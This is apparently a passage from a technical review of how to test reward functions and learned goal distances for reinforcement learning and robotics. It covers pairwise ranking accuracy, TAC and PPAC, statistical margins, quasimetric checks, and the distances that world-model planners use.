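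As a fallback, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models with different methods or data, measuring the distances among them, and putting more trust in the larger clusters. This can expose an outlier, but it works less well if the models share training data or labellers, because they may then make the same mistake.

Another way to get a reference is to infer it from expert behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, but the result may be no more reliable than the function under test. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a single policy usually fits many different rewards, so the data cannot identify the expert's actual reward. The method also has to assume how people's actions follow from their preferences. Using a STARC distance to measure error in the inferred reward, Skalse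 and Abate found that a very slight error in that assumption can produce a very large one in the reward.

Most of this mathematics is unnecessary for language models. Since the whole answer counts as one action, shaping adds a number that depends only on the prompt. This number can distort a correlation computed across many prompts, but it cancels when a tester compares two answers to the same prompt. People can judge such pairs without a reference reward.

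## Pairwise ranking tests on trajectories and answers

A tester without a reference reward can still check whether a scoring function ranks the better of two items higher. The tester needs a set of trajectories or answers, a judgement of which item in each pair is better, and the function's score for each item. The result depends heavily on how the tester scores whole trajectories, treats ties and picks the pairs.

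### From recordings to an accuracy

Tian and colleagues ran such a test on RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites evaluate robot policies. In each trial, an evaluator chooses a task, and several policies attempt it on the same robot from similar starting positions. The evaluator scores each attempt without knowing which policy produced it. Tian and colleagues paired attempts at the same task, left out pairs with equal human scores, and summed the reward model's outputs over each attempt. A pair counted as correct if the attempt with the higher human score also had the higher total.

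Summing a model's outputs over a trajectory can itself cause ranking errors. Many robot reward models estimate progress at each frame, from 0 to 1. A robot that gets halfway and then hovers for 100 frames totals about 50, while one that finishes the task in 20 frames totals about 10. The failed trajectory ranks higher even if every estimate is right. Comparing only the final-frame estimates avoids this. Tian and colleagues' formula doesn't correct for length, so some of the errors they counted may come from the summing.

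A scoring function that takes both items as input at once may favour whichever comes first. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a language model compare answers, and presents each pair in both orders for this reason.

The tester must also choose whether to count ties as wrong (as Tian and colleagues do when the model's scores tie), leave them out, or give half credit. This choice can change a model's rank substantially. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of models that score generated videos, VisionReward gives no preference on 21% of pairs. It ranks seventh of nine when ties count as wrong and second when they are left out.

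Leaving ties out lets a function skip pairs that tend to be hard. In *SESSE* (2026), a language model compares two answers on many separate criteria, and a pair is tied if the votes split evenly. When the model Gemini Flash Lite gave a single overall judgement instead, it was right on 68% of the tied pairs and 88% of the others. But only about 26 pairs were tied, and for a second model, with 213 ties, accuracy was only 3 percentage points lower on the tied pairs. Half credit for a tie is a sensible default because it is what the function would earn on average by guessing at random.

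### One preferred item against several

A tester can use sets of one preferred item and K rejected ones instead of pairs, and count a set as correct only if the preferred item scores highest. Random scoring would then be correct on average for 1/(K+1) of the sets, or 25% with three rejected answers, as in most of RewardBench 2.

A function that scores answers at random ranks the preferred answer above all three rejected ones 1/4 of the time. Three independent coin tosses would suggest 1/8, but the three comparisons all involve the same preferred answer, and if it happens to get a high score, it probably wins all three. For the same reason, the accuracy on all three comparisons together can't be calculated from the pairwise accuracy. A function that scores the preferred answer above each of three rejected answers 90% of the time may score it above all three anywhere from 70% to 90% of the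 time.

This version resembles best-of-N, where one overrated answer is enough to displace the best one, but it doesn't measure how well a model orders the rest. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests models on long research reports, in sets of up to four. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best of four reports 81% of the time and Qwen3-235B 79%, but Gemini put all four in the right order only 31% of the time, compared with 61% for Qwen. The percentages suggest there were only about 33 sets of four, though a 30-point gap is probably not luck. That gap would matter in reinforcement learning, where a policy also learns from differences between mediocre answers.

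### How many pairs are enough

If a function ranks a share $p$ of $n$ independent pairs correctly, the standard error of $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 80% on 500 pairs, that is 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many pairs.

When two functions are tested on the same pairs, only the pairs they disagree on help show which is better. Suppose one gets 400 of the 500 right and the other 385. If they disagree on 45 pairs, split 30 to 15, the difference of 3 points is about 2.2 standard errors and probably real. If they disagree on 145 pairs, split 80 to 65, the same difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) accounts for this by randomly resampling the test items 2,000 times and counting how often one judge beats the other on the same sample.

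All of this assumes that pairs are independent, but pairs that share an item are not. Thirty-two trajectories make 496 pairs, and if the function overrates one failed attempt, that single mistake can put up to 31 of them in the wrong order. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses a benchmark with three good and three bad answers per prompt, which makes nine good-bad pairs. If the nine always succeeded or failed together, treating them as independent would make the margin of error three times too small. When estimating that margin, it is safer to resample whole prompts, tasks or trajectories than individual pairs.

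### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the pairwise test into a measure called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, or TAC. A person compares trajectories, and the tester computes each trajectory's return (its discounted total reward) under the reward function. TAC is then Kendall's tau-b between the two sets of preferences:

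$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y$ is the number that only the person ties.

In their example, a car's reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A person can also rank gambles, such as a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. This gamble averages 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would not. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a TAC of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the reward function had tied the gamble with staying parked, TAC would have been 0.91, so a tie lowers TAC less than an error does.

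Gambles also help test the sizes of the gaps between rewards. The order of the three plain outcomes is the same whether a crash is worth −50 or −500, but the gamble ranks below staying parked only if a crash is worth less than −90.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant leaves TAC unchanged, as does potential shaping if both trajectories in a pair start from the same state (or the same distribution of states). If the starting states differ, some potential can reverse the pair's ranking. The proofs assume trajectories that never end. With recordings of different lengths, even adding 1 to every step's reward can change TAC, because the longer recording gains more reward.

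In a user study, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid game about eating and drinking. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without TAC and 93% of the time with it, and rated the task as less demanding with TAC. Most of the choices were easy, though, since in 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the worse function scored below 2 in the game, compared with 30 to 52 for the better one. The ranking used for TAC also came from the game's score, so the study did not test how well TAC works with inconsistent human judgements.

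Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave participants the harder task of tuning eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Policies trained on the tuned rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time for the six participants who saw TAC and 20% for the five who did not. With standard errors of 18 and 20 points, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The researchers also made a smooth version of TAC that can be used as a training objective for reward models. A high TAC on the pairs used for that training is not evidence that the reward is good, so the tester needs new pairs.

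A small set of trajectories may be enough if they are varied. In the grid game, Muslimani and colleagues drew equal numbers from poor, middling and good policies. Across 54 reward functions, TAC values from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 trajectories, and using 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. Complex tasks may need more data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that TAC reliably predicted preferences between trained racing agents only above a certain number of preferences, and that the 40 or fewer from its main experiments were probably too few.

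### Judging rewards written without the environment

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use TAC to judge rewards for their lockdown, insulin and highway tasks. Their method builds a reward without sampling the environment. Two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, agree on measurable features such as the share of the population in critical condition. The method then generates pairs of hypothetical trajectories by drawing a total for each feature, collects a preference for each pair, and fits a weight to each feature.

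For an insulin reward that puts the patient's health first, a language model that wrote the reward directly from a realistic description reached a TAC of 0.27. The new method, in which a language model labelled the imagined pairs using the same description, reached 0.85, ordering about 92% of pairs correctly. On a highway reward that weighs speed against safe distances, both approaches scored poorly (0.17 and 0.20), even though the description was far more detailed than a real stakeholder could be expected to write.

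In other experiments, the researchers used the known reward to simulate the preferences. These results are less convincing because the researchers fitted the simulated labeller to the same 500 trajectories they then used to compute TAC. Also, none of those trajectories came from a policy optimizing the learned reward, where errors in that reward would matter most.

### PPAC and the objection to binary agreement

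Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026) that pairwise agreement is too coarse to separate good reward functions from moderately good ones. They instead propose the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), which compares a whole series of policies.

The method assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal expert. It uses them to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert afterwards. It then trains a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories and improves it in small steps. Each step reweights each action's probability in proportion to $e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $A$ is how much $Q$ for that action exceeds the current policy's average and $\alpha$ sets the step size. With exact estimates, every policy in the series is better than the one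 before, so the correct order is known without further labels.

The tester runs $K$ of these policies from the starting state of each of the $N$ labelled pairs and ranks them by their average return under the candidate reward. PPAC is the average Spearman correlation $\rho$ with the correct order:

$$\text{PPAC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(\text{candidate's ranking from start } i,\ \text{correct order}).$$

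Wang and colleagues tried this on DoorKey, a grid puzzle, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They corrupted the true reward by adding a small or large bonus for an unrelated goal.

| Reward function | DoorKey: TAC | DoorKey: PPAC | HalfCheetah: TAC | HalfCheetah: PPAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
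| Small unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large unrelated bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC clearly separates the damaged rewards from the true one, and TAC doesn't. This difference is due more to the choice of trajectories than to binary agreement, since PPAC also uses only order. Every TAC pair compared a fully trained policy with a half-trained one, which are easy to tell apart, whereas Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied sample. PPAC's advantage comes from the intermediate policies, and TAC would probably have detected much of the damage if it had been computed on trajectories from those same policies.

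PPAC also requires more computation because, although it never trains a policy on the candidate reward, it trains a series of other policies and runs them in the environment. It is therefore not a purely static test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of $Q$ may be unreliable with few trajectories, in which case the order that PPAC treats as correct may be wrong.

### Robometer's ranking of robot attempts

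Liang and colleagues tested their reward model, Robometer, on new recordings from three institutions, which none of the compared models had seen in training. The number of trajectories is given as 976 in the main text and 571 in the appendix. People had labelled each attempt as failed, suboptimal or successful. The researchers compared the final scores of attempts at the same task and computed Kendall's tau-a, the version that includes tied pairs in the total number of pairs.

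The table also gives each model's value-order correlation (VOC) on successful attempts. The two RoboReward models come from *RoboReward* (2026), and ReWiND is a small network that Liang and colleagues trained on their own data.

| Reward model | VOC | Kendall's tau-a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
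| RoboReward-8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboDopamine-8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Robometer ranks attempts best, but more than half of its lead over RoboReward disappears when both train on the same data. Some of the remaining lead may come from ties, because the RoboReward models output only whole-number scores from 1 to 5 and tau-a gives no credit for a tie. ReWiND's scores partly reflect the order of frames within a successful video, but they don't reflect which attempt went better.

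Liang and colleagues also tested a separate output of Robometer that takes two videos together and predicts which is better. On pairs showing the same task done with different quality, its accuracy averaged 82.5% over six sets of recordings, with 500 comparisons per set. Counting 500 comparisons per set overstates the evidence, because one set has only 24 attempts at four tasks, two for each quality level of each task, which make 48 different pairs of unequal quality. Robometer's 75% on this set therefore has a margin of error of at least 12 points, compared with 4 for 500 independent pairs.

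### Choosing the pairs

On cross-task pairs, where one video showed the requested task and the other showed a different task, Robometer was right 97.6% of the time. Its overall accuracy would be 90% on a test with equal numbers of cross-task and same-task pairs, and 96% if nine in every ten pairs were cross-task. Cross-task pairs check that the model takes account of the instruction. But same-task pairs are closer to what training requires, because a robot learning to pour mostly needs a reward that ranks its own attempts at pouring.

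Difficulty varies within a task too. A completed pour is easier to tell from an untouched cup than from a pour that spills two nuts. An average over easy tasks, such as picking and placing, and hard ones, such as tool use, depends mostly on how many of each the benchmark contains. Results are therefore more useful when testers report them by task and by the size of the gap in human scores.

Hard pairs bring another problem, which is that people disagree about them. Suppose each label is right with probability $q$, and the function is right with probability $a$, independently. The measured accuracy is then

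$$aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

If $q$ is 0.85, two annotators agree on about 75% of pairs. A perfect function scores 85%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 78%. Muslimani and colleagues note that people find very similar trajectories hardest to tell apart, so even a perfect function would score lowest on the pairs that would best distinguish two good functions.

A tester can check whether low scores come from bad labels by having several people relabel the pairs that models get wrong. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) did this for RewardBench, a benchmark of paired answers. Three annotators each labelled 50 of the items that ten top models most often got wrong. Their majority vote agreed with the benchmark 98% of the time, so almost all of those errors were the models' own. Each attempt in the RoboArena data has a score from only one evaluator, so some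 of the apparent errors on tool use may be cases where a second person would also have disagreed with the evaluator.

### The case for recording bad behaviour

A ranking test also needs bad attempts, and these are scarce. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that the large robot data sets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they give little evidence of where acceptable behaviour ends and failure begins. Tian and colleagues argue that this is the main reason robot reward models overrate bad behaviour, and that laboratories should stop discarding failed attempts.

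For evidence, they gave GVL examples of failure. GVL prompts a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to estimate progress from video frames. Written descriptions of common failures barely helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, but not on tool use. Adding a score for every moment of each failed attempt raised it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same benchmark as the test, so the gains on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller.

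Tian and colleagues argue that more video of failures can help even though cameras miss force and touch, because human evaluators judge the same attempts well without feeling those forces. They also argue that having a model report its uncertainty is not an adequate substitute for learning from failures, because it is very hard to estimate from successes alone how often the model would approve of a failure.

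Arguments for using real failures are less convincing when they play down artificial ones. *RoboReward* found that real failures from RoboArena alone were not enough for a reward model to generalise broadly, because they came from a single type of robot. The model also needed successful videos paired with the wrong instruction or cut off before the end. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, adding failed attempts raised tau from 0.54 to 0.64, while removing artificially rewound videos lowered it from 0.64 to 0.48. Both kinds of data seem useful for training, but real failures are more important for testing, since a model could learn to recognise rewound video without learning to notice a dropped cup.

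### Gaps and missing items

Pairwise tests don't measure how far apart the scores are. Stretched, the invented function that scored a full plate at 20 instead of 4, would pass every pairwise test and still make a robot gamble on the fast pour. Testers can add gambles to the comparisons or report the gaps separately. Liang and colleagues report the average difference in final score between successes and failures, which was 0.32 for Robometer and 0.08 for a version trained only to predict progress.

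The more serious limit is that these tests can't catch errors on behaviour that nobody sampled. The robot described earlier throws the nuts in one recorded attempt in 1,000, and its learned reward overrates throwing. A test with 500 independent pairs uses 1,000 attempts, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is a throw. If one is, the function misranks a single pair, which lowers its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Imagined trajectories like those of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can include behaviour that nobody has recorded, but only for rewards computed from a list of features. To test a model that scores video, somebody has to film or simulate the throw.

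## Testing learned distances to a goal

Pairwise tests need somebody to judge which item is better. Testing a learned distance requires fewer such judgements, because any recording shows how many steps separate two of its frames, and because distances should obey a few rules whatever the task.

### Learning a distance from video

Alakuijala and colleagues learned distances from their clips of people handling objects in two ways, under the name HOLD (Human Offline Learned Distances). *Direct regression* is the step-counting method described earlier. For a frame $s_t$ and a frame $s_{t+\delta}$ that comes $\delta$ steps later, training minimises

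$$\big(d(s_t, s_{t+\delta}) - \delta\big)^2.$$

A clip of average length, 45 frames, supplies 990 such pairs.

In *time-contrastive learning*, the network turns each frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of predicting a number of steps. Training pulls embeddings together when their frames are within 0.2 seconds of each other and pushes them apart when the frames are more than 0.4 seconds apart. The distance to the goal is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the embeddings of the current frame and the goal.

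Both methods assume that the people in the videos take a fairly direct route to wherever they end up. *VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) includes a test on videos where they don't. Its distance function, which guides a robot to the place shown in a photograph, learns to predict elapsed steps from about 3,000 hours of video. When trained only on real-world video, mostly of people strolling through cities, the function gave nearly the same output for every frame, and its Kendall's tau with the true order was at most 0.23. Adding simulated walks along the shortest route to an object raised tau on real video to between 0.61 and 0.73.

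Pairing frames only within the same recording also leaves a network with no examples of unrelated places. Milikic and colleagues therefore pair frames from different recordings and label them with the maximum distance, 100 steps. A network trained with these extra pairs predicted a distance of 102 steps between a kitchen and a spaceship, while one trained without them predicted 50, the middle of the range.

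### The ranking condition

Let $\delta(s,g)$ be the number of steps an expert needs to get from state $s$ to goal $g$. Alakuijala and colleagues require the learned distance $d$ to preserve the order of these numbers:

$$\delta(s,g) > \delta(s',g) \;\Rightarrow\; d(s,g) > d(s',g),$$

and states that are equally far from the goal must get equal distances. Doubling or squaring every distance does no harm.

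Under this condition, the expert's policy remains optimal for a robot whose reward at each step is the negative of the learned distance. If actions have predictable results, no action can bring the robot more than one expert step closer to the goal. A robot that starts $\delta$ steps from the goal is therefore at least $\delta - t$ steps away after $t$ steps, and the expert is exactly that far away. By the ranking condition, the expert also has the lowest learned distance any policy could have at that time. This holds at every step, so no policy can collect more reward than the expert.

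The argument assumes that the expert takes the shortest route, that the image shows the whole state, and that the distance at the goal is zero. Alakuijala and colleagues state their result for a slightly different reward, the negative of the absolute change in distance at each step. That version must also require that the robot eventually reach the goal, because a robot that never moves receives no penalty.

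When outcomes are random, a distance can rank every state correctly and still make a gamble look like the better choice when it leaves the robot farther from the goal on average, as in the earlier example of the careful and the fast pour.

HOLD's own learned distance did not meet the condition on a task in which a simulated arm pushes a puck. With that distance as its only reward, the policy quickly moved the arm to where it was in the goal image and ignored the puck. The researchers attribute this to the network relying too heavily on the arm's position, which predicts elapsed time very well. But when they combined the distance with a reward for success, the policy learned from about a tenth of the data it needed with the success reward alone.

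### HOLD's held-out measures

Alakuijala and colleagues wanted to identify promising versions of HOLD without training a robot policy for each one, so they looked for a measure they could compute on human clips that the networks had not trained on.

- *Squared and absolute error* compare predicted and actual elapsed time. They assume that every frame brings the same amount of progress, so a person who pauses halfway makes a good distance function look wrong.
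- *Hinge loss* finds the pairs of frames in which the later one gets the larger distance to the end of the clip, and adds up the differences. Progress may be uneven, but a setback still counts as an error. Halving all distances halves the loss.
- *Misclassification rate* counts the same pairs and ignores the size of the differences. (The published formula divides by the number of frames, so the result is not a share of pairs.)
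- *Spearman correlation* compares the ranking of the frames with their order in time, much as value-order correlation does. It ignores units and allows uneven progress, but not detours.

A function that gives every frame the same distance would get a perfect score of zero on both hinge loss and misclassification rate, so neither is safe to report alone.

| Version | Network | Spearman | Misclassification | Hinge loss | Mean absolute error |
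| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | ViViT, 3 frames | 0.671 | 0.454 | 0.066 | 18.0 frames |
| Regression | ResNet-50, 1 frame | 0.714 | 0.398 | 0.023 | 17.3 frames |
| Regression | ResNet-50, 3 frames | 0.714 | 0.439 | 0.061 | 18.1 frames |
| Contrastive | ResNet-50 | 0.625 | 0.402 | – | – |
| Contrastive | ViT | 0.656 | 0.401 | – | – |

The regression networks predicted time poorly. In a 45-frame clip, guessing 22 for every frame would be wrong by about 11 frames on average, and these networks were wrong by 17 or 18. This comparison is rough because clips vary in length. Still, the Spearman figures show that a function can get much of the order right while its step counts are far off.

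None of the measures predicted how well a robot would learn. On the pushing task, the ViViT network produced the best policy of the three regression networks, though it had the lowest Spearman correlation and the highest hinge loss. Of the two contrastive networks, the one with the lower correlation also produced the better policy. These results cover only five networks and one task, and the regression policies differed slightly. The most likely reason is that the test clips show human hands, while the policies controlled a simulated robot arm.

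Milikic and colleagues got better results with test recordings from the same kind of simulated building their robot had to navigate. They kept one navigation policy fixed and swapped the distance function that supplied its input.

| Distance function | Kendall's tau, up to 50 steps | Success in navigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VLD | 0.70 | 59% |
| ViNT, retrained | 0.56 | 38% |
| VIP, retrained | 0.45 | 15% |

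The comparison covers only three functions, and it favours VLD because the policy was trained with artificial errors that imitate VLD's own. Another policy, trained with generic noise instead, succeeded only 5% of the time with VLD as its input, even though the distance function, and therefore its tau, was the same.

### Checks that need no labels

A tester can also check a distance against rules that hold for any task. *NFTR* (2026) defines a *quasimetric* as a distance that is zero between a state and itself, is positive between different states, and obeys the triangle inequality. The distance from one state to another may differ from the distance back.

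Checking the learned distance at the goal takes one evaluation per goal image, with that image as both inputs. HOLD's regression networks can output a positive distance instead of zero, because some training clips continue after the person has finished the task, so the network learns that nearly identical frames are several steps apart. Alakuijala and colleagues subtract this value from all distances to the goal and set negative results to zero.

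The triangle inequality compares a route through some third state $w$ with the distance to the goal:

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g).$$

A route through $w$ cannot be shorter than the shortest route to the goal. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) notes that the inequality also holds for distances estimated from recorded behaviour. A tester can draw triples of states from recordings and report how many violate it and by how much. According to *Physics-informed Temporal Difference Metric Learning for Robot Motion Planning* (2025), earlier travel-time functions for robots often violated the inequality because they divided straight-line distance by a learned factor.

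The difference between the two sides shows how far out of the way $w$ lies. If a single doorway joins two rooms, the difference at the doorway should be close to zero for every start in one room and every goal in the other. A large difference there means that the learned distances for that route are wrong.

A violation of the triangle inequality shows that the outputs are not consistent step counts, but the ranking may still be right. For example, squaring the distances between three points in a row, one step apart, gives 1, 1 and 4, which violates the inequality but keeps the order. A function that puts all different states at distance 1 satisfies the inequality but is useless. Milikic and colleagues tried a training objective designed to produce quasimetric distances, and its tau was 0.06 to 0.20, compared with 0.61 to 0.84 for their usual objective.

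A learned distance should be asymmetric when a change is hard to undo. For example, putting a cup back on a table takes many more steps than knocking it off. A tester can use recordings of such events to compare the learned distance from before to after with the distance in the reverse direction. Any distance between embeddings that ignores direction, including HOLD's contrastive version, fails this test automatically because it gives the same value both ways. HOLD's regression version can represent the difference because it treats its two inputs separately, but its training pairs always run forward in time, so they don't show that returning the cup from the floor takes many steps. The test is therefore worth running even when the design allows asymmetry.

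Some researchers deliberately make the distance symmetric. Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the average of the travel times in each direction. If knocking the cup down takes 1 step and putting it back takes 199, the distance is 100 both ways, which is a poor guide for a robot that is supposed to get the cup onto the floor. But *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) counts the return trip to make its planner avoid irreversible events without a separate safety rule. The planner minimises the round trip between the predicted state and the goal, using a directed distance for each leg.

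Venkattaramanujam and colleagues also found that a learned distance can change while a policy trains. They learned the distance from the policy's own recordings, and as the policy found shorter routes, the estimated distances to a given state shrank. As a result, the region that counted as "at the goal" grew. Test results from early in training may therefore not hold later. Learning the distance from random moves at the end of each episode largely avoided the problem.

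### The triplet test

A triplet test checks whether the function correctly ranks which of two items is closer to a third. *Active Metric Learning from Relative Comparisons* (2014) scores learned distances by the share of unseen triplets they get right, where guessing would get about 50%. People can supply the correct answers, and *Efficient Data Analytics on Augmented Similarity Triplets* (2019) argues that their comparisons tend to be more accurate than numerical estimates because comparing two distances is easier than measuring one.

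*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* automatically generates triplets to test the text embeddings behind its reward. "The apple is sliced" should be closer to "Slices of apple are present" than to "The apple is whole", although the last is more similar in wording. This is a good test of whether an embedding reflects meaning, but the triplets contain no information about how many steps it takes to slice an apple.

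When the third item is the goal, a triplet test checks the ranking condition on one pair of states. The errors it can detect depend on how far apart those states are. HOLD's contrastive training only requires the learned distance between frames 0.2 seconds apart to be smaller than the distance between frames more than 0.4 seconds apart. A network could meet that requirement and still rank a frame 3 seconds from the goal as closer than a frame 1 second from it.

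### Good order near the goal, bad order far away

Such errors are common in planners that use a *world model*, a network that predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions. The planner predicts the outcomes of many candidate sequences and picks the one whose final embedding is closest to that of a goal image. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this distance in TwoRoom, a simulation in which an agent moves between two rooms through a doorway. For every agent position on a grid, it compared the embedding distance to the goal with the length of the shortest path there.

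In one example, the Spearman correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole map. The learned distance was misleadingly low in some regions far from the goal, and in every failed run the agent got stuck in one region. With the most distant goals, the planner succeeded 27% of the time. The embeddings contained the agent's position, so You and colleagues kept them and instead measured distance along chains of neighbouring embeddings, which raised the success rate to 95%. Distance along these chains is the same in both directions, so it still cannot represent changes that are hard to reverse, such as dropping a cup.

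Embeddings not trained for planning may not indicate the distance to a goal. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) compared embedding distance with the length of the shortest plan for 21,003 pairs of states and goals, and concluded that embedding distance does not reflect plan length.

Testers should therefore report results separately for near and distant states. When Milikic and colleagues left out frames within 20 steps of the goal, VLD's tau fell from 0.70 to 0.40. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found a similar gap in planning success in another two-room simulation, where plain embedding distance led the agent to 21 of 25 goals in its own room and 6 of 25 in the other. They then trained a small network to adjust the embeddings, using the order of frames in the planner's own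 successful runs and some comparisons from failed ones. With this adjustment, the agent reached 24 of 25 goals in the other room. Across 16 combinations of layout and goal, all in layouts new to the network, the share of position pairs ranked in the right order rose from 72% to 86%.

The reference distance matters too. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, compared three distances in TwoRoom on goals 100 steps away.

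| Distance used by the planner | Correlation with straight-line distance | Goals reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance between embeddings | 0.44 | 26% |
| Distance between positions read from the embeddings | 0.99 | 88% |
| Learned from elapsed steps | 0.82 | 98% |

A tester who used straight-line distance as the ground truth would have picked the second-best function. For positions the same straight-line distance apart, the function learned from elapsed steps gives distances about 24% larger when a wall separates them, which is correct for an agent that has to walk around the wall. The gap between 88% and 98% is only five goals out of 50, and the results come from a single simple environment.

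The order reversed with another version of the world model, whose predictions were less accurate. The planner reached 34% of the goals with the step-based distance and 70% with the position-based one. Singh had first trained the step-based distance on real frames, and its errors were 74% larger on predicted states. Retraining it on both kinds of state removed most of that difference, but the planner still reached fewer goals with it than with the position-based distance. A test on real frames can therefore miss errors that affect planning, because the planner scores predicted states.

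### Ranking actions instead of states

All the tests so far compare states, but a planner has to compare actions. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested comparisons between actions on simulated tasks such as opening a door or closing a drawer. They trained world models on top of five existing image and video encoders, the networks that produce the embeddings.

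At several points in a successful expert demonstration, the researchers took the expert's next few actions and 100 random action sequences of the same length. The world model predicted $K$ steps of each sequence. The target was the expert's actual observation $L$ steps later, and each sequence's score was how close its closest predicted state came to that target. The *expert percentile* is the percentage of random sequences that scored better than the expert's, so 0 is perfect and 50 is chance. They call a target distance $L$ reliable if the average percentile is 10 or less.

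With five-step predictions, the longest reliable distance was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder. The tasks take an expert 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger did not extend the range, but predicting further ahead did, as these expert percentiles for one encoder show:

| Steps predicted ($K$) | Target 1 step away | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
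| 10 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the drawer-closing task, with five-step predictions and a target 20 steps away, about 75% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

Inaccurate predictions were not the main reason success fell for more distant targets. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts perfectly, and scored outcomes by how far the hand and objects were from their target positions. With five-step predictions, success over 16 tasks still fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away.

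Along the expert demonstrations, the embedding distance to the target fell almost steadily, so it would have scored well on a test that compares distance with the order of frames. But such a test only includes states the expert visited, and a planner also has to score the states that other actions would lead to. When the target is far away, a few good steps and a few bad ones end at nearly the same distance from it. On one task, the best random sequence scored 40% below the average when the target was five steps away, but only 3% below when it was twenty steps away.

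Detours make this worse. A gripper may have to move around a handle before it can pull, which at first increases the distance to the goal. If the prediction ends before the pull begins, the expert's actions look worse than actions that accomplish nothing. Mylonas and Spyropoulos describe the same problem for an agent that must walk away from its goal to reach a doorway.

Even without detours, a high correlation over a whole demonstration can hide errors that are large for a single decision. Suppose a demonstration lasts 50 steps and the learned distance has random errors with a standard deviation of 5 steps. Its correlation with the true distance is about 0.94. But if two actions lead to states that differ by one step, the function picks the better one only 56% of the time. (Errors on similar states are often similar, so a real function may do better than this.)

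In principle, a short prediction should be enough for any target. The expert's next five actions end five steps closer to the goal, and no other five actions can do better, so a distance that met HOLD's ranking condition would never score another sequence above them. Distance between positions or embeddings doesn't meet that condition. Singh's results support this explanation. With the step-based distance, the planner reached 98% of goals, whether they were 25 or 100 steps away, while predicting only 25 steps ahead. But Alrasheed and colleagues also tried learned scores trained on demonstrations, and these worked no better in control than plain embedding distance, so it is still unclear whether a learned step count can remove the limit on robot tasks.

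The practical alternative is to give the planner targets close enough for its predictions to reach. When the planner received only an image of the finished task, it succeeded 30% of the time with five-step predictions and 47% with thirty-step predictions, using the same amount of computation. Giving the five-step planner intermediate targets five steps ahead raised its success rate to 76%, but those targets came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot would not normally have.

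The result also depends on which action sequences the expert's is compared with. When the encoders were tested with twenty-step predictions and a target twenty steps away, all five ranked the expert almost perfectly against random sequences. When Alrasheed and colleagues instead used slightly altered copies of the expert's actions, the percentiles ranged from 13 to 35, and the encoder that had been best in the five-step test came fourth. Random actions are easy to outrank, so a good percentile against them is a minimum requirement.

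The test did well as a rough screen. On eight further tasks, the researchers predicted at least 95% success where the reliable distance was above zero and at most 30% where it was zero, and they were right about seven. They caution that the measure is designed to compare planners that share a scoring function, not different scoring functions.

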